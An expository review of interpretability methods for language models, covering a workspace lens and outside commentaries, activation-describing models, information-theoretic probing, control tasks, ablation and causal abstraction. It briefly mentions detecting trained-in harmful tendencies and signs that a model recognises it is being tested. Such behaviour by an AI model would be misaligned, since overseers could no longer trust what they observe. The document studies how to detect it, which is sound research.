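Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, and published their commentaries as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, accepted the central claim that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps, and that the lens gives approximate access to it. He was less sure about its details. He expects the lens to produce many false positives, and thinks it will be better for suggesting hypotheses than confirming them.

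Nanda also considered another explanation of the swaps. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general representation of Frenchness with a "capital city" direction and arrive at Paris in one step, without first working out "France" and then looking up its capital. Swapping "France" for another country would then work only because it partly swaps the answer too. He thought the original experiments were evidence against this, because swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did.

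Nanda's team got less clear results when it repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight Chinese model. Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, as we would expect if the rival explanation were true. Nanda suspects that the questions his team used were too easy. The cross-language results replicated, but the arithmetic and rhyme results did not, possibly because the team made mistakes or because the model was weaker. The evidence that models store intermediate steps that the lens can read is therefore strong for Claude and mixed for Qwen.

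Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who work on the possibility of AI consciousness, agreed that some internal representations are available for both report and reasoning, but were not convinced that these form a unified system. They noted that the lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so the directions' wide influence is not very surprising. They also doubted that tokens correspond to the model's concepts. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" are separate tokens, though the model may have a single concept for all three, and it may have a concept of a sheepdog with no matching token. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, made a similar point about the estimate that the workspace holds about 25 concepts at once, since several tokens may reflect one idea.

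The lens removes part of the presupposition, because the model's own behaviour, rather than the researcher, links a direction to the word "spider". But a disposition to write "spider" is not enough to count as a representation of spiders. The change in the number of legs is better evidence of one, though the researchers had to know how many legs an ant has to recognise that change as the right one.

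A list of words also doesn't show how the words fit together. Chalmers distinguishes finding a system's concepts from finding what it believes or wants. He observes that active concepts for *kill* and *humans* are compatible with both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" likewise doesn't show how the model connects them.

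### Language models that describe activations

Whole sentences can express such connections, so some researchers train language models to describe activations in ordinary prose. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models to take activations and a question as input and answer in words. The researchers know the answers to some of the training questions because they know the text that produced the activations. In another training task, the models predict the words surrounding the point that an activation came from, which needs no human labelling. The trained "oracle" can answer questions that were not in its training data.

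A natural language autoencoder describes activations without needing questions about them. One model turns an activation into a passage of text, another tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. It has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but with words in place of the latents, so the features don't have to be labeled afterward.

Fluent descriptions add the risk of what Gurnee and colleagues call confabulation, where a description is plausible but has no basis in the activation. Suppose a describer receives an activation from the question about the web-spinning animal and reports that the model is thinking of a spider. The describer may have read this from the activation, or it may have recovered the question from the activation and answered it from its own knowledge. In the second case, it would give the same description even if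 the original model could not answer the question.

Even if an activation can be rebuilt accurately from a description, the description may reveal nothing about what the model computed from the text. The input text determines the activation, so a description that only repeated the input could in principle contain everything needed to rebuild it.

A simple check is to give a language model the input text without the activation and see whether it does as well as a model given the activation. Millicent Li and colleagues (2025) made comparisons of this kind in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* They found that a model could do well on existing benchmarks without access to the internal activity being described, and that descriptions often reflected the describing model's own knowledge. Better tests use information that isn't in the input text,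 so that a guess based on the text alone can't explain success. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles could recover facts and harmful tendencies that researchers had trained into a model and that the input did not mention.

An intervention would be an even more direct test. One could keep the question about the web-spinning animal the same, replace "spider" with "ant" in the activation, and see whether the description changes too. If it still mentions a spider, the describer is probably working out the answer itself.

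Researchers can also check whether different methods agree. Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs that a model recognises it is being tested, and compared the results from the lens with those from natural language autoencoders. Nanda took the agreement between the two methods as some support for each, but noted that both depend on the structure of the model's embedding space, so they could make the same errors. He also did not trust the autoencoders' descriptions enough to grade other methods against them.

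Oracles are still trained on some labels, spread over many questions, and they depend on that training generalizing to new questions. Natural language autoencoders use no labels, but they still depend on a describer that learned language from people.

### Whether human words fit

Every method so far gives its results in human language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) object to this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They start from the premise that humans and machines sort the world into different concepts. If so, a familiar word will often fit a machine's concept only loosely, and explaining a model in familiar words will hide the difference. They propose coining new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. A useful neologism must be general enough to apply in many contexts but specific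 enough to convey something precise.

To show that this is feasible, they taught a language model new words by adding them to its vocabulary and training only their embeddings. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied. These experiments support the easier half of the proposal, because length and variety are human concepts that the researchers chose and could measure. It is much harder to find a concept that belongs to the model and then get people to understand it.

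Preliminary results from Nanda's team suggest that what a method can find depends partly on the vocabulary it uses. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that each represent a whole phrase. Some of these, with meanings like "what does this mean", appeared in the readout when the model processed an ambiguous sentence, such as a line that could be either prose or poetry. Steering the model away from them made it worse at recognising puns and rhymes. The team suspects that English-language models do something similar, but that the lens cannot show it because English has no single token for it.

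The vocabulary argument does not show that we cannot understand such concepts. People can use a phrase, such as "what does this mean", to describe a concept they have no word for. Language models also learn from human text and have to produce more of it, which favours organising at least some of their processing around human words. Nanda suggests a similar reason why the lens works at all: many parts of a network need to use the same direction for each concept, and the direction that leads to saying the word is a natural candidate.

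That reason would weaken in models that do long stretches of reasoning in vectors instead of text. Nanda warns that their internal states could drift until they have no clear counterpart in human language. Researchers would then be closer to the situation the philosopher David Lewis described in the 1970s, which Chalmers uses as a model for interpreting AI. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from those facts alone what he believes, wants and means. A sparse autoencoder could still divide such a model's activations into features, but researchers would have to infer each feature's meaning from when it occurred and what changed when they altered it.

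## What probe accuracy measures

Suppose a linear probe for grammatical number classifies 96% of new sentences correctly. That figure depends on the network's activations, the kind of probe, and the number of labelled sentences available to the researcher. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers studying ELMo and BERT, language models much smaller than today's, argued about how to separate these influences. Much of current probing practice comes from that argument.

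### Information in bits

One proposal was to treat a probe as an instrument for measuring information in Claude Shannon's sense. Let Y be the label, X the input text and H the activation. Shannon measured uncertainty about Y by its entropy, which we can write as S because H is taken:

S(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, S(Y) is 1 bit. If 85% are singular, it is about 0.61 bits, because a guess of "singular" is usually right anyway. The mutual information between the label and the activation is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces this uncertainty:

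I(Y;H) = S(Y) − S(Y|H),

where S(Y|H) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the activation.

Researchers can't compute S(Y|H) directly because they don't know the true probabilities, but they can estimate it with a probe. Let q(y|h) be the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. The expected value of −log₂ q(y|h) equals S(Y|H) plus a non-negative error that depends on how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Subtracting this expected value from S(Y) therefore gives an estimate of I(Y;H) that, sampling error aside, is never too high. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) therefore concluded that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can build, however complex, which went against the usual advice to keep probes simple.

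They also proved something awkward for their own measure. A network computes H from X by a fixed rule, so anyone with the text and the network could work out the activation. The activation can't tell them anything about the label that the text didn't already. This is a case of the data-processing inequality:

I(Y;H) ≤ I(Y;X).

Pimentel and colleagues showed that BERT's activations contain as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, on the mild assumption that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. Under that assumption, the sentence could in principle be recovered from its activations, so no information is lost. Random weights would almost certainly also give different sentences different activations, so an untrained network has as much information about grammar, in this sense, as a trained one. We would therefore learn about language from a perfect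 probe, but nothing about the network.

The result is even stranger for a property like truth. A network has to learn which city is the capital of Australia, because the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" doesn't show whether it is true. But mutual information is defined using the true probabilities, so it describes an observer who already knows which sentences are true. That observer needs only the sentence to tell whether it is true, so a network that has learned every capital provides no further information.

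Pimentel and colleagues used real probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, from either BERT's activations or fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the BERT probe left 0.23 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, and the fastText probe left 0.39. In Basque, the BERT probe left more, 0.36 bits against 0.29. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. A perfect probe could never do worse on BERT than on fastText, because BERT's activation identifies the word, and the word determines the fastText vector. The real probes had therefore failed to extract all the information in BERT's activations. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a precise account of how easily a probe can extract information, and left that to others.

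### Usable information

A footnote in their paper mentions one candidate. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a pile of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For everyone else they are close to useless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use, such as all linear probes:

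I_V(H→Y) = S_V(Y) − S_V(Y|H).

Here S_V(Y|H) is the lowest expected value of −log₂ f(y|h) that any predictor f in the family V can reach, and S_V(Y) is the corresponding minimum when the predictors don't see the activation. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference S_V(Y) − S_V(Y|H) equals the mutual information. For smaller families the data-processing inequality can fail, because processing can make information usable without adding any in Shannon's sense, as decrypting a message does.

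Suppose an activation carries two values, a and b, along separate directions. The value a is +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and b is the same for the verb. All four combinations are equally common. We want to know whether the subject and verb disagree, as in "the keys is". This is an exclusive-or property because it holds when exactly one of the two is plural.

| a (subject) | b (verb) | Disagree? | max(0, a − b) | max(0, b − a) | Sum of the two, minus 1 |
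|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Disagreement is equally common with singular and plural subjects, and with singular and plural verbs, so no weighted sum of a and b helps. The best linear probe gives every sentence a 0.5 probability of disagreement, so it performs at chance and the linear usable information is 0 bits. (A line that cuts off one corner would classify three of the four combinations correctly, but any probabilities based on it would have a higher average loss, so the standard fitting procedure doesn't choose it.) A probe with two hidden units can compute the fourth and fifth columns, and the last column is then positive exactly when subject and verb disagree. The usable information for probes of this kind is 1 bit, the maximum possible.

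Suppose a later layer of the network compares the same two quantities and writes the result along a separate direction. The linear usable information rises from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. The nonlinear probe would have scored perfectly at both layers, so we couldn't use it to determine where, or whether, the network compares subject and verb. The colour of an Othello disc has the same structure because it depends on the combination of whose disc it is and whose turn it is.

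*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses this definition to compare representations, and points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

The same framework helps compare a layer with a baseline. Say a label has two parts, a word's class and its number, each worth 1 bit. A linear probe can read only the class from the word's embedding and only the number from a later layer. If we score the two separately and subtract, we get 1 − 1 = 0, as though the layer had added nothing. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead compares a probe that reads both the embedding and the layer's activation to one that reads the embedding and zeros in place of the activation. Here the difference is 1 bit, which is what the layer added.

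### Fitting any labels at all

A high score isn't trustworthy just because the probe is linear. For an activation h of d numbers, a linear probe has d weights w and a bias b, so it has d + 1 adjustable numbers. If we label d + 1 sentences by tossing a coin, then to fit them perfectly it is enough for w·h + b to equal +1 for every sentence labelled "plural" and −1 for every other one. These d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns have a solution whenever the points are in general position (in two dimensions, whenever the three points don't lie on one line). So with activations of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can fit random labels on 4,097 sentences perfectly. This isn't guaranteed for more than d + 1 points. The exclusive-or table has four points in two dimensions, and no line separates its two labels.

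When a probe is trained on only a few sentences, its accuracy on those sentences is uninformative, and only its accuracy on new ones is useful. But new sentences consist mostly of words from the training set, so a probe that has memorised word labels, such as "walk" as a verb, will do quite well on them even if it has learned nothing about how the network handles context.

### Random labels for words

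Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They built a control task by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags of a standard corpus. If "cat" was tagged as a verb, it counted as a verb wherever it occurred. ELMo can't have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

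| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the simpler probe by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by over twenty points on the random ones. In the task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the same kind of probe scored 93.0 on a random rule and 92.3 on real grammar. But it also beat the simpler probe on real grammar by about three points, so Hewitt and Liang did not recommend simple probes for every task.

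Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe's accuracy was 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to read from that layer.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that there is nothing wrong with memorising, since people also have to memorise which words are nouns. They also argued that a control tag never depends on context, so the ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table, and choosing probes for selectivity amounts to choosing ones that are bad at looking things up.

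*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model itself for the tag. This probe scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, that made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to a doubtful assumption behind control tasks, that activations can't contain information about random tags. Strictly speaking, they do contain it, because an activation identifies the word and the word determines the tag. Selectivity is better understood as a measure of how much more easily a given probe, with a given amount of data, learns the real tags than random ones.

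Researchers still use control tasks, which were invented for older models. Barez and colleagues cover them in their survey, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one in the original way, by giving each word a random tag. Others have adapted the idea to different shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26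 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The random-word version guards against only one shortcut, so researchers now have to consider which shortcuts their own data allows.

### Counting the effort

Comparing probes by accuracy ignores how hard it was to learn to predict the labels from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difficulty by description length, the fewest bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a simple rule connects the activations to the labels, the sender needs to transmit little more than that rule. Otherwise, the sender has to transmit nearly all the labels individually.

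In the easiest version to run, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. She and Bob then train identical probes on that batch, and she uses her probe's predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gave probability q takes −log₂ q bits. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until Alice has sent the full set. A pattern that the probe can learn from a few examples saves bits on almost every later batch, while tags that it has to memorise word by word continue to require bits as long as new words appear.

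Accuracy gave a misleading result where description length did not. On ELMo's embedding layer, which represents words without context, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the description length was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones. At the next layer the gap grew to 96 against 515. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the embedding layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but description length was never shorter for the random tags.

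They also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the embedding layer. For parts of speech, the first-layer accuracies were similar (97.8 for ELMo and 95.7 for the random copy), but the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. When the task was to tell whether two phrases refer to the same thing, ELMo's second layer had a shorter description length than the random copy on the version of the measure described above (55 kilobits against 65), but a slightly longer one on a version that counts the size of the probe directly (56.8 against 54.3). Description length still depends on the type of probe that Alice and Bob agree to use, so researchers still have to choose one.

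### Simple probes and complex ones

Hewitt and Liang noticed that their nonlinear probe tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural names much more often than their linear probe did. They suspected that the activations carried separate cues for being a name and for looking plural, and that the nonlinear probe had combined them when the network had not. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the nonlinear probe made fewer mistakes overall, so it was less likely to be misleading about what the activations encode.

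Each side is right about the quantity it cares about. The total number of errors matters for measuring how much information the activations hold, and the stronger probe is better for that purpose. But what the network represents depends heavily on whether the network or the probe did the combining, which the total number of errors doesn't show. Hewitt and Liang therefore have the stronger argument when the goal is to ground claims about representation, though their explanation of the errors is only a hypothesis.

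The usual argument for linear probes is that the next layer can directly use whatever they can read. This is a good reason to take linear decodability seriously, but not to use only linear probes, because layers also apply nonlinear functions. A single layer can easily compute the two hidden units in the exclusive-or example. A simple probe can also miss a lot of information, as happened with the colours in Othello.

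The dispute over strong and weak probes may matter less than it seems, because their results are informative in opposite cases. If a linear probe succeeds after training on a few hundred sentences, it can't have computed much itself, so the property was already easy to extract from the activations. If a large probe with plenty of data fails, the property is probably hard for the rest of the network to extract as well. The results are ambiguous when the large probe succeeds and the small one fails. Researchers can at least show when this happens by reporting scores for several probe sizes and amounts of training data.

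### Dead salmon

Even when a simple probe succeeds, training may not have produced the layout that makes the information easy to read. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

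*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers have the same kind of problem. It collects cases in which methods produced plausible findings on networks with random weights. These methods include saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input said to matter), probes, methods for finding circuits, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction, which matches a network to a simpler algorithm. In the paper's own demonstration, a completely random BERT processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and its activations contained components that correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also scored above chance on held-out sentences.

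Correcting for the number of tests would get rid of those correlations. It wouldn't help where the effect is large compared with guessing but no larger than a random network would give. For such cases the proposed remedy is a hypothesis test. Choose a statistic, such as the probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network and for B random networks with the same architecture. Then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

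With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which just gets below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies the test to linear probes, using 100 random networks in each case. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. In the last case, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the later layers had random weights. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location. This fell to about 38% by the last random layer, and the trained network's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

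The sentiment result leaves open whether BERT has learned anything about sentiment. Words like "awful" are strong clues to sentiment, and a probe can still detect them in a random network's activations, so the experiment can't separate what BERT computes from what the words alone reveal. The choice of random network also determines what such a test can show. The geography test's baseline includes Pythia's trained embeddings, so the test measures what the later layers add rather than everything the model has learned. A random rotation of the activations, another null model the paper lists, would be useless for an ordinary linear probe because the probe's weights can rotate to match, leaving the score unchanged.

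*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards false positives of this kind as the smaller part of the problem. The larger part is that several incompatible explanations often fit the evidence equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. For instance, a probe for plurality might equally be a probe for word length, and beating any number of random networks would not settle which of the two it reads. The paper recommends that researchers narrow the range of explanations they admit or report all the ones that fit. It also lists a simpler error, which is to measure whether a concept is linearly decodable and report that the network computes it. According to the paper, comparisons with random networks and similar baselines can address much of this error.

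### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists had already argued over whether being able to decode information from brain activity is evidence that the brain represents it. Since the early 2000s, many have trained classifiers, usually linear ones, to tell from patterns of brain activity whether a person is looking at, say, a face or a house. They treat success as evidence of representation because a neuron, very roughly, adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough. So if a linear classifier can read something from a brain area, a neuron further along could read it too.

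*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2019) names this inference the decoder's dictum and argues that it is false. A classifier will use any difference between the patterns that improves its accuracy, including differences the brain doesn't use, and the experimenter often can't tell which differences the classifier used. The information may also be readable by neurons that never read it.

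The data-processing inequality gives some support to critics of the decoder's dictum, which treats successful decoding as evidence of representation. Everything the brain learns about an image has to pass through the retina, so a powerful enough decoder could in principle detect faces from retinal activity, but hardly anyone would say that the retina represents faces. Defenders of the dictum can answer that they use linear decoders because a linear decoder would do badly on the retina. This is a fair reply, but in giving it they concede that the evidence depends on the form the information takes and not only on its presence. Even when information is linearly decodable, the brain may not use it.

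Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein want neuroscientists to keep using decoding but connect it to behaviour, for instance by checking whether people categorise a picture faster when the brain activity it evokes lies further from the classifier's boundary. A similar test would be easy to run on a language model. Researchers could take the sentences with plural subjects that the number probe misclassifies as singular, and check whether the model is unusually likely to continue them with "is". If so, the probe's errors would correlate with the model's, although nobody trained the probe on the model's output. That would be better evidence than accuracy, but still only a correlation. A confusing sentence might cause errors in the probe and the model for separate reasons, and to rule that out researchers have to change the activation directly.

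## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

To test whether a language model uses the grammatical number that a probe reads, researchers can erase that information from an activation and see whether the model gets worse at choosing between "is" and "are". However, it is hard to confirm that the edit erased all of the information about number, and equally hard to confirm that it erased nothing else.

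Harding turns the idea into a procedure, starting from three criteria common in the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could misrepresent the property. A successful probe is enough to meet the first criterion. Harding describes interventions to test the other two. Ablating the information tests whether the system uses it, and correcting the information tests whether the activation misrepresented the input. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete one.

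### Ablating a direction

The simplest way to ablate what a linear probe reads is to remove the part of the activation h that lies along the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − (w·h / |w|²) w

Here |w|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in w. Suppose activations have only two numbers, with w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1). Then w·h = 10 and |w|² = 25, so we subtract (10/25) × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6) from h and get h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's weighted sum is now 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. If we do this to every activation, the sum is 0 for every sentence, and the probe can no longer distinguish singular from plural.

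The edit also affects other probes. A probe for tense with weights (1, 0) would read 2 before the edit and 0.8 after. A probe with weights (4, −3) would read 5 both times, because its direction is perpendicular to w. So ablating number disturbs every linear property whose direction isn't perpendicular to the number direction. Some overlap is unavoidable once there are more properties than dimensions.

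Harding gives an example of how ablating a property could mislead researchers. Given "The man with the children ... at us", with the verb hidden, BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". After researchers ablate grammatical number, BERT no longer prefers either verb. That could be because BERT was using number, or because the edit also scrambled the information about which words depend on which, so that BERT could no longer identify "man" as the subject. Harding therefore adds a control condition, which requires probes for all other properties to give nearly the same predictions after the edit as before. Researchers can check this only for properties they have thought of, but training extra probes takes little compute. They can also compare the edit with random edits of the same size.

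The opposite error is to conclude that BERT doesn't use number when the ablation has only left some of it behind. Several directions may carry number, and removing one leaves the others. Iterative nullspace projection addresses this by training a probe, removing its direction, and repeating on what remains until no linear probe succeeds. Even then, Harding notes, a nonlinear probe can sometimes recover the property, and later layers might be able to as well.

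Later layers never produce an explicit label such as "plural", so Harding treats probes as proxies for the ways those layers might plausibly read an activation. An ablation then has to increase every successful proxy's uncertainty about the property. Harding says that plausible proxies should fit the architecture of the later layers and be no more complex than necessary, but doesn't specify further which probes qualify.

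### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) ran a well-known early test of whether a model uses what a probe finds. They used iterative nullspace projection to remove linguistic properties, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations, and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. Removing any set of directions does some damage, so they compared the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. They found that how well a probe could decode a property was not correlated with how much BERT relied on that property to predict words.

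Harding's two conditions suggest some caution about the individual results. We have no reason to expect the projection to leave other properties unchanged. In "John danced waltzes across the room", erasing the part of speech of "waltzes" could also change what a probe detects about "danced". A large drop in performance is therefore only rough evidence that BERT uses the erased property. A small drop doesn't rule out that BERT extracts the property nonlinearly.

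If a linear probe decodes a property well, but removing everything linear probes can find about it leaves the model's predictions intact, then the model did not need what the probe detected. This general lesson is safer than the individual results, and it does not depend on the size of the model.

### Correcting a mistake

To correct an activation instead of ablating it, we move it until the probe gives the true label. In the two-number example, subtracting twice as much, 0.8 × (3, 4), gives (−0.4, −2.2), and the probe's sum changes from 10 to −10. If the input was singular, the probe now classifies it correctly.

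According to Harding, an activation misrepresents a property if correcting only that property in the activation improves the system's output. In the earlier example, BERT rejected the sentence about John's waltzes, perhaps because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, moving the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. If BERT still rejects it, either the explanation is wrong or the mistake is at another layer.

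The test can also show that the probe is at fault. If the probe says "verb" while the rest of BERT already treats the word as a noun, pushing the activation further towards "noun" should bring no improvement. (Whether this criterion also settles *what* an activation represents is a further question.)

The Othello edits, which changed the probe's prediction for a square by adjusting the activation in small steps, were close to corrections of this kind. Harding suggests adding a penalty to such procedures for every change in other probes' predictions, which would steer the search toward an edit that leaves those predictions unchanged.

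### Swapping parts of two runs

Another test, the interchange intervention, takes its replacement values from the network itself. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy part of the activation from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. They need a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows to predict the resulting output. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a hypothesis is correct. Roughly, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

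Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if the first pair match and to 0 otherwise, sets B₂ the same way for the second pair, and answers "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

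They also describe a small network that performs the task by arithmetic. Let the inputs x₁ to x₄ each be 0 or 1. The first layer has four units:

- max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are both 0 exactly when the first pair match
- max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃), which do the same for the second pair.

Let a be the sum of the first two units and b the sum of the other two. The remaining layers compute max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)), and the network answers "yes" if the result is 0. If exactly one pair matches, the result is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is "no". Otherwise, the result is 0.

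No single unit holds B₂, but the last two units together do: B₂ is 1 when they are equal. An interchange intervention tests this.

| Run | Inputs | Units for first pair | Units for second pair | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Second input | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| First, with the second pair's units from the second input | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | yes |

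The algorithm gives the same answer when we make the same change to it. The first input has B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1, and setting B₂ to 0 makes them equal. Both unedited runs ended in "no", so the swap can't have worked by copying an answer from one run to the other.

Geiger and colleagues argue that B₂ also meets Harding's criteria. B₂ carries information about whether the second pair match, and the system uses that information. If we set B₂ to 0 when the pair do match, the system gives the wrong answer we would expect if B₂ misrepresented the pair.

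Researchers summarise many such swaps by interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Harding cautions that tests taking their replacement values from other inputs assume the network represented those inputs correctly, which is sometimes in doubt.

### Variables spread over many neurons

Trained networks are rarely organized this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers looking for the same algorithm in a trained network could not match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of neurons. They found the algorithm only after rotating the activation space so that each variable corresponded to some of the new coordinates.

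They found the rotation with distributed alignment search. This method uses an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns an activation into an equally long list of new coordinates. It applies φ to the activations from both inputs, swaps the coordinates assigned to one variable, applies the inverse of φ to recover an ordinary activation, and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts only φ, not the network, until the outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's.

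The alignment map is a trained model, much like a probe, with the algorithm's answers as its labels. A powerful alignment map, like a powerful probe, may therefore learn to compute those answers itself rather than find them in the model's representations.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the worry is justified. If φ can be any reversible function at all, then for any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five assumptions, some alignment map makes the algorithm a perfect abstraction of the network. The assumptions are:

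1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
4. The network has room for every variable of the algorithm, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Large language models plausibly satisfy the first four, at least approximately, for most algorithms that anyone would propose.

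To see roughly why the theorem holds, suppose we try to "find" B₂ at some layer of a network that may never compute it. Each activation identifies its input, so a complicated enough φ can write the value of B₂ into one coordinate and a code for the entire input into a spare one. If we replace the value of B₂ with a different value from another input, the two coordinates become inconsistent. For example, the code may be for an input whose second pair match, while the other coordinate holds the value for a pair that differ. No real input produces this combination, so we can choose which activation the inverse of φ maps it to. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm gives after the swap, and we choose that one. If the swap doesn't change the value of B₂, the inverse returns the original activation, and by the fifth assumption the network's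 answer is already right.

In effect, φ contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network contributes distinct activations and a full range of possible outputs, from which we can learn very little about how it works.

Philosophers have long known weaker results of this kind. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational ones is allowed, then almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Newman's objection to structural accounts of knowledge has a similar form. Many people hoped to avoid this problem by requiring that the mapping also get the effects of interventions right. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the new theorem is a stronger triviality argument, because it holds even when the mapping meets that requirement.

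### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They compared three kinds of alignment map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, a linear one (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), and a nonlinear one (a reversible neural network).

The equality task experiments used a small network with three layers. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons separate there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the difference between layers that seemed to show where the network stores its variables disappeared. The most complex maps still scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

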